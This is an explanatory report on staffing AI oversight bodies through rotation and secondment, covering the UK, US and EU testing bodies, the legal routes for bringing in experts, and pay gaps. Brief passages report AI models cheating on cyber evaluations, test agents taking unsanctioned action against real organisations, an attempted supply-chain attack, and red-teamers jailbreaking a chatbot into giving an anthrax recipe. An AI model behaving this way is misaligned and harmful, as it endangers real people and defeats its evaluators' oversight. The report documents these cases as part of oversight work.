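# Rotating technical experts through AI oversight bodies: secondment, confidentiality and pay

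## Why oversight bodies need experts from industry

Several governments now run bodies that test advanced AI models, sometimes before the public can use them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, got access to the model and tested it by having it attack simulated computer systems. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a simulation of a complete attack with many steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the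 model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, and in 3 out of 10 attempts it completed a 32-step attack that gave it control of a whole simulated corporate network. That network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a company that had them.

Running such a test takes people with experience of how these models work, and most of them work for AI companies, including the ones being tested. Some governments therefore bring in these experts temporarily. An expert spends a year or two in an oversight body, meaning a public institution that tests, inspects or regulates AI systems, and then leaves, often for industry. Arrangements like this are called rotation. It is not obvious that a government can staff its oversight this way while keeping its independence and its secrets, or that the work can continue through constant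 turnover.

### What the work demands

When an AI model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have known how to bring it out. AI Security Institute researchers found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes both the ability they measure and how fast the whole field appears to be moving. A tester who sets the limit too low may therefore report that a dangerous model is safe.

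Good scores can mislead too. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so someone has to read the record of what the model did to work out whether a good score reflects the skill being tested. The tests can also do damage. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under the institute's control took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, changed the security of its testing environment, and in October published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain.

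The institute also tests safeguards, the filters and training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers pass such findings to the company concerned, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

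A job notice for that team, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, gives a fair idea of who can do this work. (A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses.) The institute wanted hands-on research experience with large language models (in training, fine-tuning, evaluation or safety), publications at leading machine-learning conferences, and the ability to write clean research code. Experience of shipping complex technical products would help.

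### Where those people are

Many academics have worked on language models, but far fewer people have worked on the most capable ones, because only a handful of companies have the computing power and money to train them. Much of what those companies' engineers learn is never published. The New York Times noted that the institute's own researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

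The institute's recruiting is consistent with this. Its staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, became chief scientist and research director, though Irving has since left his post. This evidence covers only one employer's hiring, so it can't establish where AI experts work in general. The institute also has an incentive to advertise its famous recruits.

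A public body can develop good testers without hiring them all from industry. The institute has also drawn staff from universities and the intelligence agencies, and Xander Davies, who helps lead its red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The institute's researchers have invented attack methods of their own. Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 5 presented the institute's cyber testing alongside the company's own, which suggests that Anthropic thought the outside testing added something. But a public body has a much harder time developing people who know how a company trains its models, or where in that process something might go wrong.

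That knowledge also goes out of date quickly. When the new British government decided to reorganise the department that houses the institute, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the change would take 12 months. Computer Weekly quoted Tarassenko as calling that "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". If that is roughly right, an engineer who left a company two years ago is six generations behind on its methods. This is the best argument for rotating experts rather than hiring them permanently. It is also a problem for rotation, because a borrowed expert who needs six months to settle in has by then lost some of the current knowledge that made the loan worthwhile.

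### Three oversight bodies

Three institutions come up often in discussions of staffing AI oversight. They differ in their legal powers, funding and size.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, advises the British government and its allies on the results, and funds outside research. It started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was later called the AI Safety Institute. It has no regulatory power, so a company can legally refuse it access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the government and at the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

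The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, promised it an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The New York Times's figure of £360 million makes sense only as a total over several years. The newspaper also reported roughly 100 employees, but the institute counts more than 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff is probably somewhat larger than the newspaper's figure.

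The American counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department that the Biden administration created as the US AI Safety Institute. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing them before deployment. It has worked with companies under voluntary agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That comparison is about right, since £66 million was worth some $88 million at the exchange rate of spring 2026. A reliable headcount is harder to find, though the story called the centre "tiny".

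The US AI testing centre's position inside the government is unsettled, so an engineer thinking of spending a year there cannot be sure who will be in charge by the end of it. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The director before that had lost the job within days, a few months earlier. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

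The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model. Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

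Published staff counts for the Office range from about 40 to more than 140, mostly because they cover different things:

- More than 140 people work in the whole Office, by the count that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the European Parliament before the new powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported the reply.
- More than 40 of those work in the AI safety unit. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.
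- A later figure of 71, in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, covers two units together: the one that deals with risks from the most advanced models and the one that handles regulation and compliance.

The Commission expects those two units to gain about 40 posts during 2027, which would enlarge them by more than half. A panel of 60 independent scientific experts also supports the Office. The Office's budget is hard to isolate because the Office sits within one of the Commission's large departments.

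Oversight bodies' technical access has not matched their legal power. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it had no legal right to it. The EU, which had by far the strongest law, was still months away from being able to demand anything. Mythos prompted a member of parliament to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and Virkkunen gave her figures in reply. A body that depends on companies' goodwill needs experts whose findings are useful enough that companies want to cooperate. A regulator that can insist on access still needs experts who know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is incomplete.

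### Borrowing an expert

Suppose an engineer at an AI company agrees to spend a year testing models at the British institute. If she remains employed by the company, the arrangement is a secondment. The company is her home employer, the organisation she comes from and may return to, and the institute is the host body, where she serves. The institute already takes people on secondment, and its job notices state that their benefits may differ. If she instead resigns and takes a government job for a fixed period, she has a term appointment, which also counts as rotation.

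Much of her pay at the company is probably equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Companies usually promise a quantity and release it over several years, and each portion "vests" when it becomes the employee's own. Say the company has promised her 4,000 shares, with 1,000 vesting at the end of each year. If she resigns after two years to join the government, she keeps the 2,000 that have vested and normally gives up the rest. A secondment may let the vesting continue, if the company agrees, because she remains its employee. She would then be judging AI models while her stake in a company that makes them grew by 1,000 shares a year.

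Resigning does not entirely remove the problem, since she would still own her vested shares. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the British institute, backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by the spring of 2026.

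### Governance networks

Oversight bodies also work together in governance networks, which share information, methods and occasionally staff. These networks often span several countries and sometimes include expert panels. The main one for AI has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator (British government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025).

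So far the members have mostly shared methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may run joint tests and share results "as appropriate", a wording that commits them to little. By the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first guide to best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers topics such as choosing the right benchmark, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's full capabilities. The French member added a paper on what evaluators should do first when time, computing, access and expertise are all limited.

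The network's four priorities do not include lending staff between members. However, two members, the British and American institutes, signed a separate agreement in April 2024 to "enable expert talent transfers" as well as joint testing and shared access to models. These transfers would move staff between governments, in addition to any movement between government and industry.

### What rotation leaves to settle

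Someone has to decide who pays the engineer in the example. Most offers for the institute's technical jobs are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and some of its staff have turned down packages worth millions. If her company makes up the difference in pay, the body that oversees the company relies on the company's money.

Someone also has to decide whom a seconded expert serves. During her year at the institute she takes instructions from it, but her long-term career may be with her old employer, and the next model she works on could belong to that company or a direct rival.

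A seconded expert will return to her company with sensitive knowledge, which raises the question of what she may later reveal. She may have seen competitors' unreleased models and the weak points in their safeguards. She will also know the oversight body's tests, many of which it keeps private. If her company learned them in advance, it could train its next model to pass them.

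## The legal forms of temporary service

Governments can use several legal arrangements to bring in an engineer for a year of testing AI models. The arrangements differ in which organisation employs the engineer, which one pays her, which one gives her instructions, and whether she has a right to return to her old job. Different organisations can fill these roles. For example, a company may employ and pay an engineer who takes all her daily instructions from a public body.

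Most of the detail here is American because *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025 by LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation), covers the US options at length. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example is a US citizen who works for a for-profit AI company in San Francisco, and the US AI testing centre in the Commerce Department wants to bring her in temporarily.

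### Secondment

In a secondment, an expert remains employed by her home organisation while the host body directs her daily work. The two organisations agree on who pays her, and she returns to her job there when the secondment ends.

The main American law on temporary service is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which federal agencies use to borrow people from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and other nonprofits. The agency first certifies that the person's employer is eligible, which for a nonprofit means checking its tax status. An agency can certify an employer only when it has a particular person in mind, but the certification is permanent and other agencies may be able to rely on it. The person must have worked for the employer for at least 90 days.

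The agency and the lender then negotiate an agreement. They can divide the costs however they choose. The agency can pay all, some or none of the salary, and a charitable foundation can cover the cost by giving the money to the lender. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended once, for up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to the lender for at least 12 months.

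The borrowed expert can lead a project and assign work, but cannot formally supervise federal employees, for example by rating their annual performance. Some experts become federal employees for the duration of the assignment and others don't, but the government's ethics rules generally cover both. Either side can end the assignment at any time, though the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advises 30 days' notice. The assignment ends automatically if the expert leaves the lending employer.

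So the agency directs the expert's work, but the lender can recall the expert at any time. LawAI worries mainly about recalls during an emergency, when a university or research group may decide that it needs its AI specialists more than the government does. One expert told the institute that academics can struggle to get leave for IPA service even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice.

Our engineer can't use the IPA because it excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose. OpenAI has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, so its eligibility is unclear and would depend partly on which part employs the person. The IPA is open to groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An oversight body can therefore use it to borrow people who test advanced models, but generally not the people who train them. LawAI suggests that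 Congress could open the IPA to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

The Pentagon can already take staff on secondment from companies. Under its public-private talent exchange (section 1599g of Title 10 of the US Code), a company can lend an employee for three months to two years, or up to four years for a critical need. The company keeps paying her and can't bill the government for her pay. She may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to her company. That restriction may be tolerable in much defence work, but it would severely limit her work in AI oversight, because it would bar her from seeing information such as the test results of a rival's unreleased model. The Commerce Department couldn't use this law anyway, because it covers only the Defense Department.

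The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a lighter scheme, Industry 100, in which companies lend it staff, usually part-time, and keep paying them. An engineer who works at the centre one day a week keeps up with her own field. She also carries knowledge between the two organisations every week, while a full-time secondee does so once.

### Unpaid leave and a term appointment

The engineer could instead take unpaid leave from her company to serve a term appointment in government. The largest current American scheme of this kind is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years.

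Tech Force has two kinds of recruit, though the publicity tends to blur the distinction. Nearly all are early-career engineers and data specialists, who apply through a public job notice and needn't have an employer to go back to. Partner companies also nominate a small number of experienced engineering managers to lead them. Only these managers are really on loan from industry. The first of them started work at OPM in June 2026.

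OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, but each agency hires and pays its own and sets their work. Agencies hire them under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the usual competitive procedures. A current vacancy on USAJOBS, *Mission Engineer*, offers a term of up to two years that the agency can extend to four.

If our engineer came in as a manager, the agency would employ, pay and instruct her, which answers three of the questions. Her right to return is less certain. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying that managers "effectively take a leave of absence", though the set-up may vary by company, and reports that the idea is for them to be able to go back to their old jobs. LawAI's *US Tech Force* adds that, according to the programme's website, managers are expected either to take unpaid leave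 or to leave their company altogether. Her return would therefore depend on the terms of her leave or, if she resigned, on whatever the company had promised her.

When reporters asked about such details at the launch, OPM referred them to the individual companies. The companies said little beyond their general interest in working with the government, according to NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’*. Early-career recruits have an even weaker promise, since partner companies have committed only to considering them for jobs afterwards (Fortune, 2025).

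An engineer's options also depend on her employer. The 29 partners that OPM named at the launch included OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic was not among them or the nine companies that OPM added later. An Anthropic engineer could still apply for a federal job, but she'd have to arrange her own leave.

### Part-time service

A third option is for her to keep her job and work for the government some of the time. American law lets an agency appoint her as a special government employee if it expects her to serve no more than 130 days in any 365. The agency must make that estimate in good faith before she starts. If the work unexpectedly exceeds the limit, she keeps the status for the rest of the year.

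The main attraction is that a special government employee may accept pay from others for her government work, which ordinary federal employees may not do. Her company can therefore keep paying her normal salary for the days she spends at the testing centre, whether or not the government also pays her. She also faces somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules, but she still may not take part in a matter that would directly affect her own finances or her employer's. This would probably keep her away from tests of her own company's models.

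The centre must first appoint her by some other route, because the status is not itself a way of hiring someone. It could appoint her as an expert or consultant, a route open to people from any employer. However, experts and consultants are not allowed to do the work of an agency's regular staff, which at a testing centre includes testing models. The centre could instead use a Schedule A category for scientific and technical experts, which has no such restriction.

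Part-time experts are fairly common in the federal government. Between 2005 and 2014, agencies had an average of about 2,000 special government employees a year, not counting those on federal boards.

### A reserve for emergencies

The fourth arrangement is a National AI Reserve Corps, which LawAI proposed. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, put them through security clearance, train them, and leave them in their normal jobs until an AI-related crisis. LawAI's examples include the theft of a powerful model and an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. LawAI thinks the government would need outside experts within days or weeks, while even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

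Reservists would serve as special government employees, so the 130-day limit would apply to them. Their companies would pay them except during a call-up, when the government would. LawAI wants the government to encourage companies to make up any shortfall in pay. Reservists would have job protections similar to those of military reservists, whom American employers must generally take back after service. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the law would secure the engineer's job, rather than her company's goodwill or her existing contract.

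Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves tend to coordinate poorly, because their members have hardly worked together and don't know who is in charge. LawAI therefore suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, with some held alongside big AI conferences that many reservists attend anyway.

The proposal is less definite about where to put the reserve:

- The White House has prestige, but its programmes are vulnerable to a change of administration.
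- The Department of Energy has a great deal of scientific staff, but emergency response is not its main job.
- The Department of Homeland Security does respond to emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme it ran.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the AI testing centre, knows the subject best but may not have the capacity.

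A reserve would also have trouble if the crisis involved a model from one of the reservists' own companies. The people who know that model best would have the clearest conflict of interest, and their employer would want to keep them at the company. If most reservists came from two or three companies, the reserve could lose many of its members just when it needed them. It would have to recruit widely, and probably take more people from nonprofits and universities than their share of the expertise would suggest.

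### One engineer under each arrangement

The table compares the four arrangements for the engineer, with the IPA standing for secondment.

| | Secondment under the IPA | Leave plus term appointment (Tech Force manager) | Special government employee | AI reserve (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she use it? | No, her company is for-profit | Yes, if her company nominates her | Yes | Yes |
| Who employs her? | Her home employer; sometimes the agency as well | The agency | Both | Her home employer; the agency as well during a call-up |
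| Who pays her? | Either or both, by agreement | The agency | Either or both | Her home employer; the agency during a call-up, perhaps with a company top-up |
| Who gives her instructions? | The agency | The agency | The agency on government days, her company on the others | The agency during a call-up, otherwise her company |
| Can she go back? | Yes, she never left | Depends on her company | Yes, she never left | Yes, with legal protection |
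| How long can she serve? | Two years, plus up to two more | Usually two years, sometimes up to four | 130 days in a year | 130 days in a year |

If she wants to test models full-time for a year, the part-time status and the reserve are too short, and she is not eligible for the IPA. Her remaining option is a term appointment, with leave from her company if it will grant it. Tech Force's record is therefore the most useful American evidence on whether such appointments work at scale.

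### What Tech Force has delivered

OPM first aimed to recruit 1,000 people to Tech Force by the end of March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative*, 2025), but it did not send agencies their first lists of candidates until that month. In late May, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that the programme had hired 180 to 200 people, ten of whom had started work. Kevin Hennecken, who runs the programme, was by then hoping for 300 to 500 people by the end of the summer (FedScoop, 2026). In June, about 60 were at work. On 17 November, Scott Kupor said Tech Force had "just about 500 engineers" (Alder, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

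After eleven months, Tech Force had half of its first cohort. Recruitment has sped up a lot, adding roughly 440 people between June and mid-November. At that rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, by which time the earliest recruits will have served half of their two years.

Five hundred is still a large number for this kind of programme. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, had about 70 in its 2024 cohort. But the Trump administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government before it started recruiting, according to Nextgov/FCW, so Tech Force has replaced about one in forty of them.

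### Why hiring takes so long

At the beginning of June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 911 eligible Tech Force candidates, who had already completed a technical assessment and an interview, were available to hire. Only about 60 recruits were at work that month, so the slow start was due to a delay somewhere between OPM listing candidates and agencies bringing them on, not a shortage of applicants.

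The same memo lists the tasks that delay selection: finding interview panellists, classifying the job, confirming funding, starting the security check and onboarding the recruit. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, gave an example of slow onboarding at a conference in June. She said that Hennecken could bring the department 300 people and the department's human resources office might still take a month to process them, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, blamed the priority that veterans get in federal hiring. His agency responded by temporarily placing him on leave.

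Money is probably part of it too. OPM runs the programme, but each agency has to find the salaries in its own budget, and LawAI pointed out early in 2026 that Congress had given no dedicated funding. LawAI also cited the Presidential Management Fellows programme, in which OPM picked the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them, much as in Tech Force. Over the ten years before the government ended that programme in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably discouraged hiring. Some finalists probably also gave up waiting and went elsewhere, and an AI engineer with other offers is even more likely to do so.

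Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each of these causes contributed. Their effects add up because an agency often can't begin one step until it has finished another.

Security clearances can take longer than all the other steps combined. According to LawAI, a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the candidate's family, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Moving a cleared person from one agency to another can add weeks or months, because agencies don't always accept each other's decisions. Past drug use is another problem, since some agencies overlook it after a few years and others show almost no tolerance.

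Non-citizens can't get a clearance, although some can get limited access by other means. This affects AI more than most fields, because 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022 went to people who weren't US citizens. A testing centre that requires clearances for everyone therefore excludes a large share of possible recruits.

An agency can shorten the wait with an interim clearance, which lets someone start after an initial review while the full investigation continues. This can save several months, but some agencies seldom use it, and others restrict the person's work so heavily that starting early achieves little. Some political appointees have received clearances within weeks or even days, so the government can move faster. Doing that for a thousand engineers would require many more investigators or delay other people's clearances.

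### How much of it is oversight

Very little of Tech Force's published work involves overseeing AI companies. All 911 candidates in Kupor's memo were in the government's information technology job category: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. *Making Government Cool Again* (Kupor, 2025) gives examples of recruits' work, including AI for defence, modern software for the tax and social security agencies, and changes to the Medicare system. LawAI reviewed the programme's materials and found projects in AI implementation, application development and data modernisation, but none in evaluating or monitoring AI models.

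The later recruiting drives are similar. In July the Pentagon began a campaign called War Force, which it described as part of a strategy to automate and improve government technology (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*). The Mission Engineer vacancy, open in December, is for someone to simulate missiles, aircraft and sensors.

A few Tech Force recruits may be doing unpublicised oversight work. The Commerce Department takes part in the programme, and its AI testing centre could presumably ask for some of them. LawAI argued that model evaluation would suit Tech Force well and might help with recruitment, because it offers national security work that engineers can't easily get elsewhere. But the 500 engineers shouldn't count as 500 people for AI oversight, and the true figure may be close to zero. Tech Force does show that the government can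 put hundreds of technologists into two-year posts under existing law, and that the government's own procedures delayed the programme by many months.

### How much of a term is useful

Those months matter more for rotation than for permanent hiring, because a body that rotates its experts has to hire for the same post again and again. A simple calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that a new expert needs three months to learn the job and spends the last three months winding down: finishing reports, handing over, and arranging the return to industry. Suppose also that the post stands empty for six months between one holder and the next, which is a reasonable guess given the hiring and clearance times above. Then

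productive share = (term − learning − winding down) ÷ (term + gap)

The post is productive for 18 months out of every 30 (60%) with a 24-month term, but only 6 months out of every 18 (33%) with a 12-month term. Halving the term cuts the useful work in each stint by two-thirds because learning and winding down take just as long.

These inputs are assumptions and will vary by expert. Someone who has run cyber evaluations at an AI company, for example, may be useful within weeks. But the two-year term would still come out ahead even if the assumptions were quite far off. With only one month each for learning and winding down, the shares become 73% for the two-year term and 56% for the one-year term.

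The gap between one expert leaving and the next arriving is the easiest thing to change. The host body knows a rotating expert's departure date from the first day, so it can begin looking for a successor six or nine months ahead. It could also have the successor arrive three months before the predecessor leaves, to learn the job while the predecessor winds down. The table shows the effect on a single post.

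| What happens between holders | 24-month term | 12-month term |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month gap, for instance after a slow clearance | 18 months in 36 (50%) | 6 in 24 (25%) |
| 6-month gap | 18 in 30 (60%) | 6 in 18 (33%) |
| No gap | 18 in 24 (75%) | 6 in 12 (50%) |
| 3-month overlap | 18 in 21 (86%) | 6 in 9 (67%) |

The cost per month of useful work is the same in every row, even though the host body pays two people for one post during those three months of overlap. Under a two-year term, the host pays each holder 24 months of salary and gets 18 productive months, whether or not terms overlap. An empty post saves money only because nobody is doing the work. An overlap does require permission to employ two people in one post for a while, and a successor who has cleared security on time.

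A good handover helps less than closing the gap between postings. If thorough notes and well-documented test code cut the learning period from three months to one, the figure for a two-year post with a six-month gap rises from 60% to 67%. Closing the gap instead raises it to 75%. Handover also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. If a tester leaves without explaining why a test is set up as it is, the successor may repeat an old mistake or produce results that can't be compared with last year's.

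The time needed to learn the job also counts against very short or part-time service. Three months of learning is about 63 working days, nearly half the days a special government employee may work in a year. An Industry 100 secondee working one day a week would need more than a year to complete them. Agencies can hire quickly through the Schedule A route for critical hiring needs, but it allows only 60 days of work in any 12 months. On these assumptions, someone hired this way would leave before becoming useful. Part-time service suits people who already know the host body's work or who are brought in to advise on a narrow question. The proposed reserve would partly avoid the problem by training people in advance.

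### Longer terms and permanent jobs

A host body can also extend the term. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, another federal scheme for technologists, appoints people for 12 months and can extend them to two years, according to its *Common questions*. On the assumptions above, that extension takes a post from 33% to 60%. An extension to four years, the most that Tech Force's vacancy allows, would take it to 78%.

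The calculation treats every productive month as equally valuable, but an engineer's knowledge of the newest models goes out of date. At Tarassenko's rate of three generations a year, an engineer in the fourth year of a term is at least nine generations behind her old company's methods. She will have learned a lot about testing by then, and may be the host body's best tester, but she can no longer tell it much about current industry practice. Two years looks like a fair compromise for people whom the host body wants for their inside knowledge, but there is little reason to make people leave at all if it wants them as testers.

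Some temporary staff would stay if they could. Kuang (2026), who directs the US Digital Corps, reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of the 71 fellows who finished the programme in summer 2026 went on to full-time government jobs. Those fellows were at the start of their careers, and a senior engineer with a well-paid job waiting at an AI company would be much less likely to stay. But even if only half of the people in two-year posts stayed for another two years, the productive share would rise from 60% to about 71%.

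Tech Force is not set up to encourage this. Its recruits can apply for other government jobs when their terms end, but OPM has promised them a recruiting fair with the partner companies, and Kupor has presented movement between government and industry as an advantage of the scheme. LawAI recommends giving people who complete the programme "non-competitive eligibility", which would let agencies hire them into permanent posts without an open competition. The White House could grant this by executive order, as it has for former Peace Corps volunteers, and could make it last up to three years so that people could work in industry first and then return. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which James Walkinshaw, a member of the House of Representatives, sponsored in November 2026.

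Permanent staff will fall behind the industry unless they sometimes go and work in it. LawAI suggests sending federal employees to Tech Force's partner companies for one or two years, and Hennecken told FedScoop that OPM wants to do more of this, perhaps starting with NASA. As he understood it, NASA staff had previously gone to companies such as Boeing for only a week or two, and he thought people would need longer to understand a place properly. An oversight body would have to be careful about where it sent people, since a tester who spends a year at an AI company will return to test the models of a company she has worked for.

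## How large the pay gap is

An expert who moves from an AI company to a public body usually takes a lower salary, but the salary cut may be less than half of what she loses. She may also give up unvested equity, along with any rise in its value while she is away. Public employers tend to pay more into pensions, which narrows the gap. Tax takes a larger share of a high income, so the gap in take-home pay is much smaller than the gap in gross pay. Shares that have already vested are not part of the loss, though they affect whether she can afford to go.

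### What public bodies pay

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical jobs on its red team, lists five pay levels. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance, and the institute also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension.

| Level | Salary | Base part of it | Pension contribution on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
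| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The allowance earns no pension, so the 28.97% pension contribution comes to only about 15% of total salary at level 7. A promotion from level 6 to level 7 does not increase the contribution. The AI Security Institute used the same pay scale when it advertised jobs on controlling AI agents in August 2026.

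Other British public research pays much less. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that relies heavily on government money. In June 2026 it offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post as an offensive security engineer, building and testing AI-assisted hacking techniques with government partners. The top of that range is £13,535 below the lowest salary on the AI Security Institute's scale, even though candidates must be eligible for one of the strictest British security clearances. The Turing's better-paid fixed-term posts, in environmental research, paid up to £89,633.

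The EU AI Office plans to fill its 40 or so new posts with contract staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total, and lists the grades but not the pay. The best available figures are from 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's recent job postings. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so they usually keep more of their salary. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

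Most professional staff in the American federal government are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with a supplement for expensive areas. The law caps their salaries at the rate for a certain rank of senior political appointee, which is $197,200 in 2026. In San Francisco, most of the steps in the top grade reach the cap, so they pay the same. Agencies can exceed it only under special pay rules. OPM advertised roughly $150,000 to $200,000 for Tech Force at launch, so even early-career recruits can earn close to the cap, which leaves little room for a raise. At $1.33 to the pound, the cap is about £148,000, almost the same as the British institute's top salary.

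### What AI companies pay

The closest match for a tester at the British institute is probably an alignment researcher at Anthropic's London office. The institute's red team has a group that looks for deception and sabotage in AI models, and Anthropic's researchers study similar failures. In mid-2026, the jobs site Built In listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post as "mid level", with a salary of 260,000 to 370,000 a year. The listing omits the currency, but it is probably pounds, because Anthropic's own older notice for the same job offered £250,000 to £270,000. If so, even the bottom of the newer range is £115,000 above the institute's top salary.

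Some advertised salaries are much higher. City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* found research engineering jobs at Anthropic in London paying up to £630,000 in May 2026, though most people won't get the top of that range. Google DeepMind appears to pay less. Its *Research Scientist, Verified Code Generation, DeepMind* (2026) offers $207,000 to $301,000 to people with a doctorate and four years' experience, and its *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) offers $147,000 to $210,000 to people with two years' experience. Both jobs can be in London or California, and the dollar figures probably apply to California.

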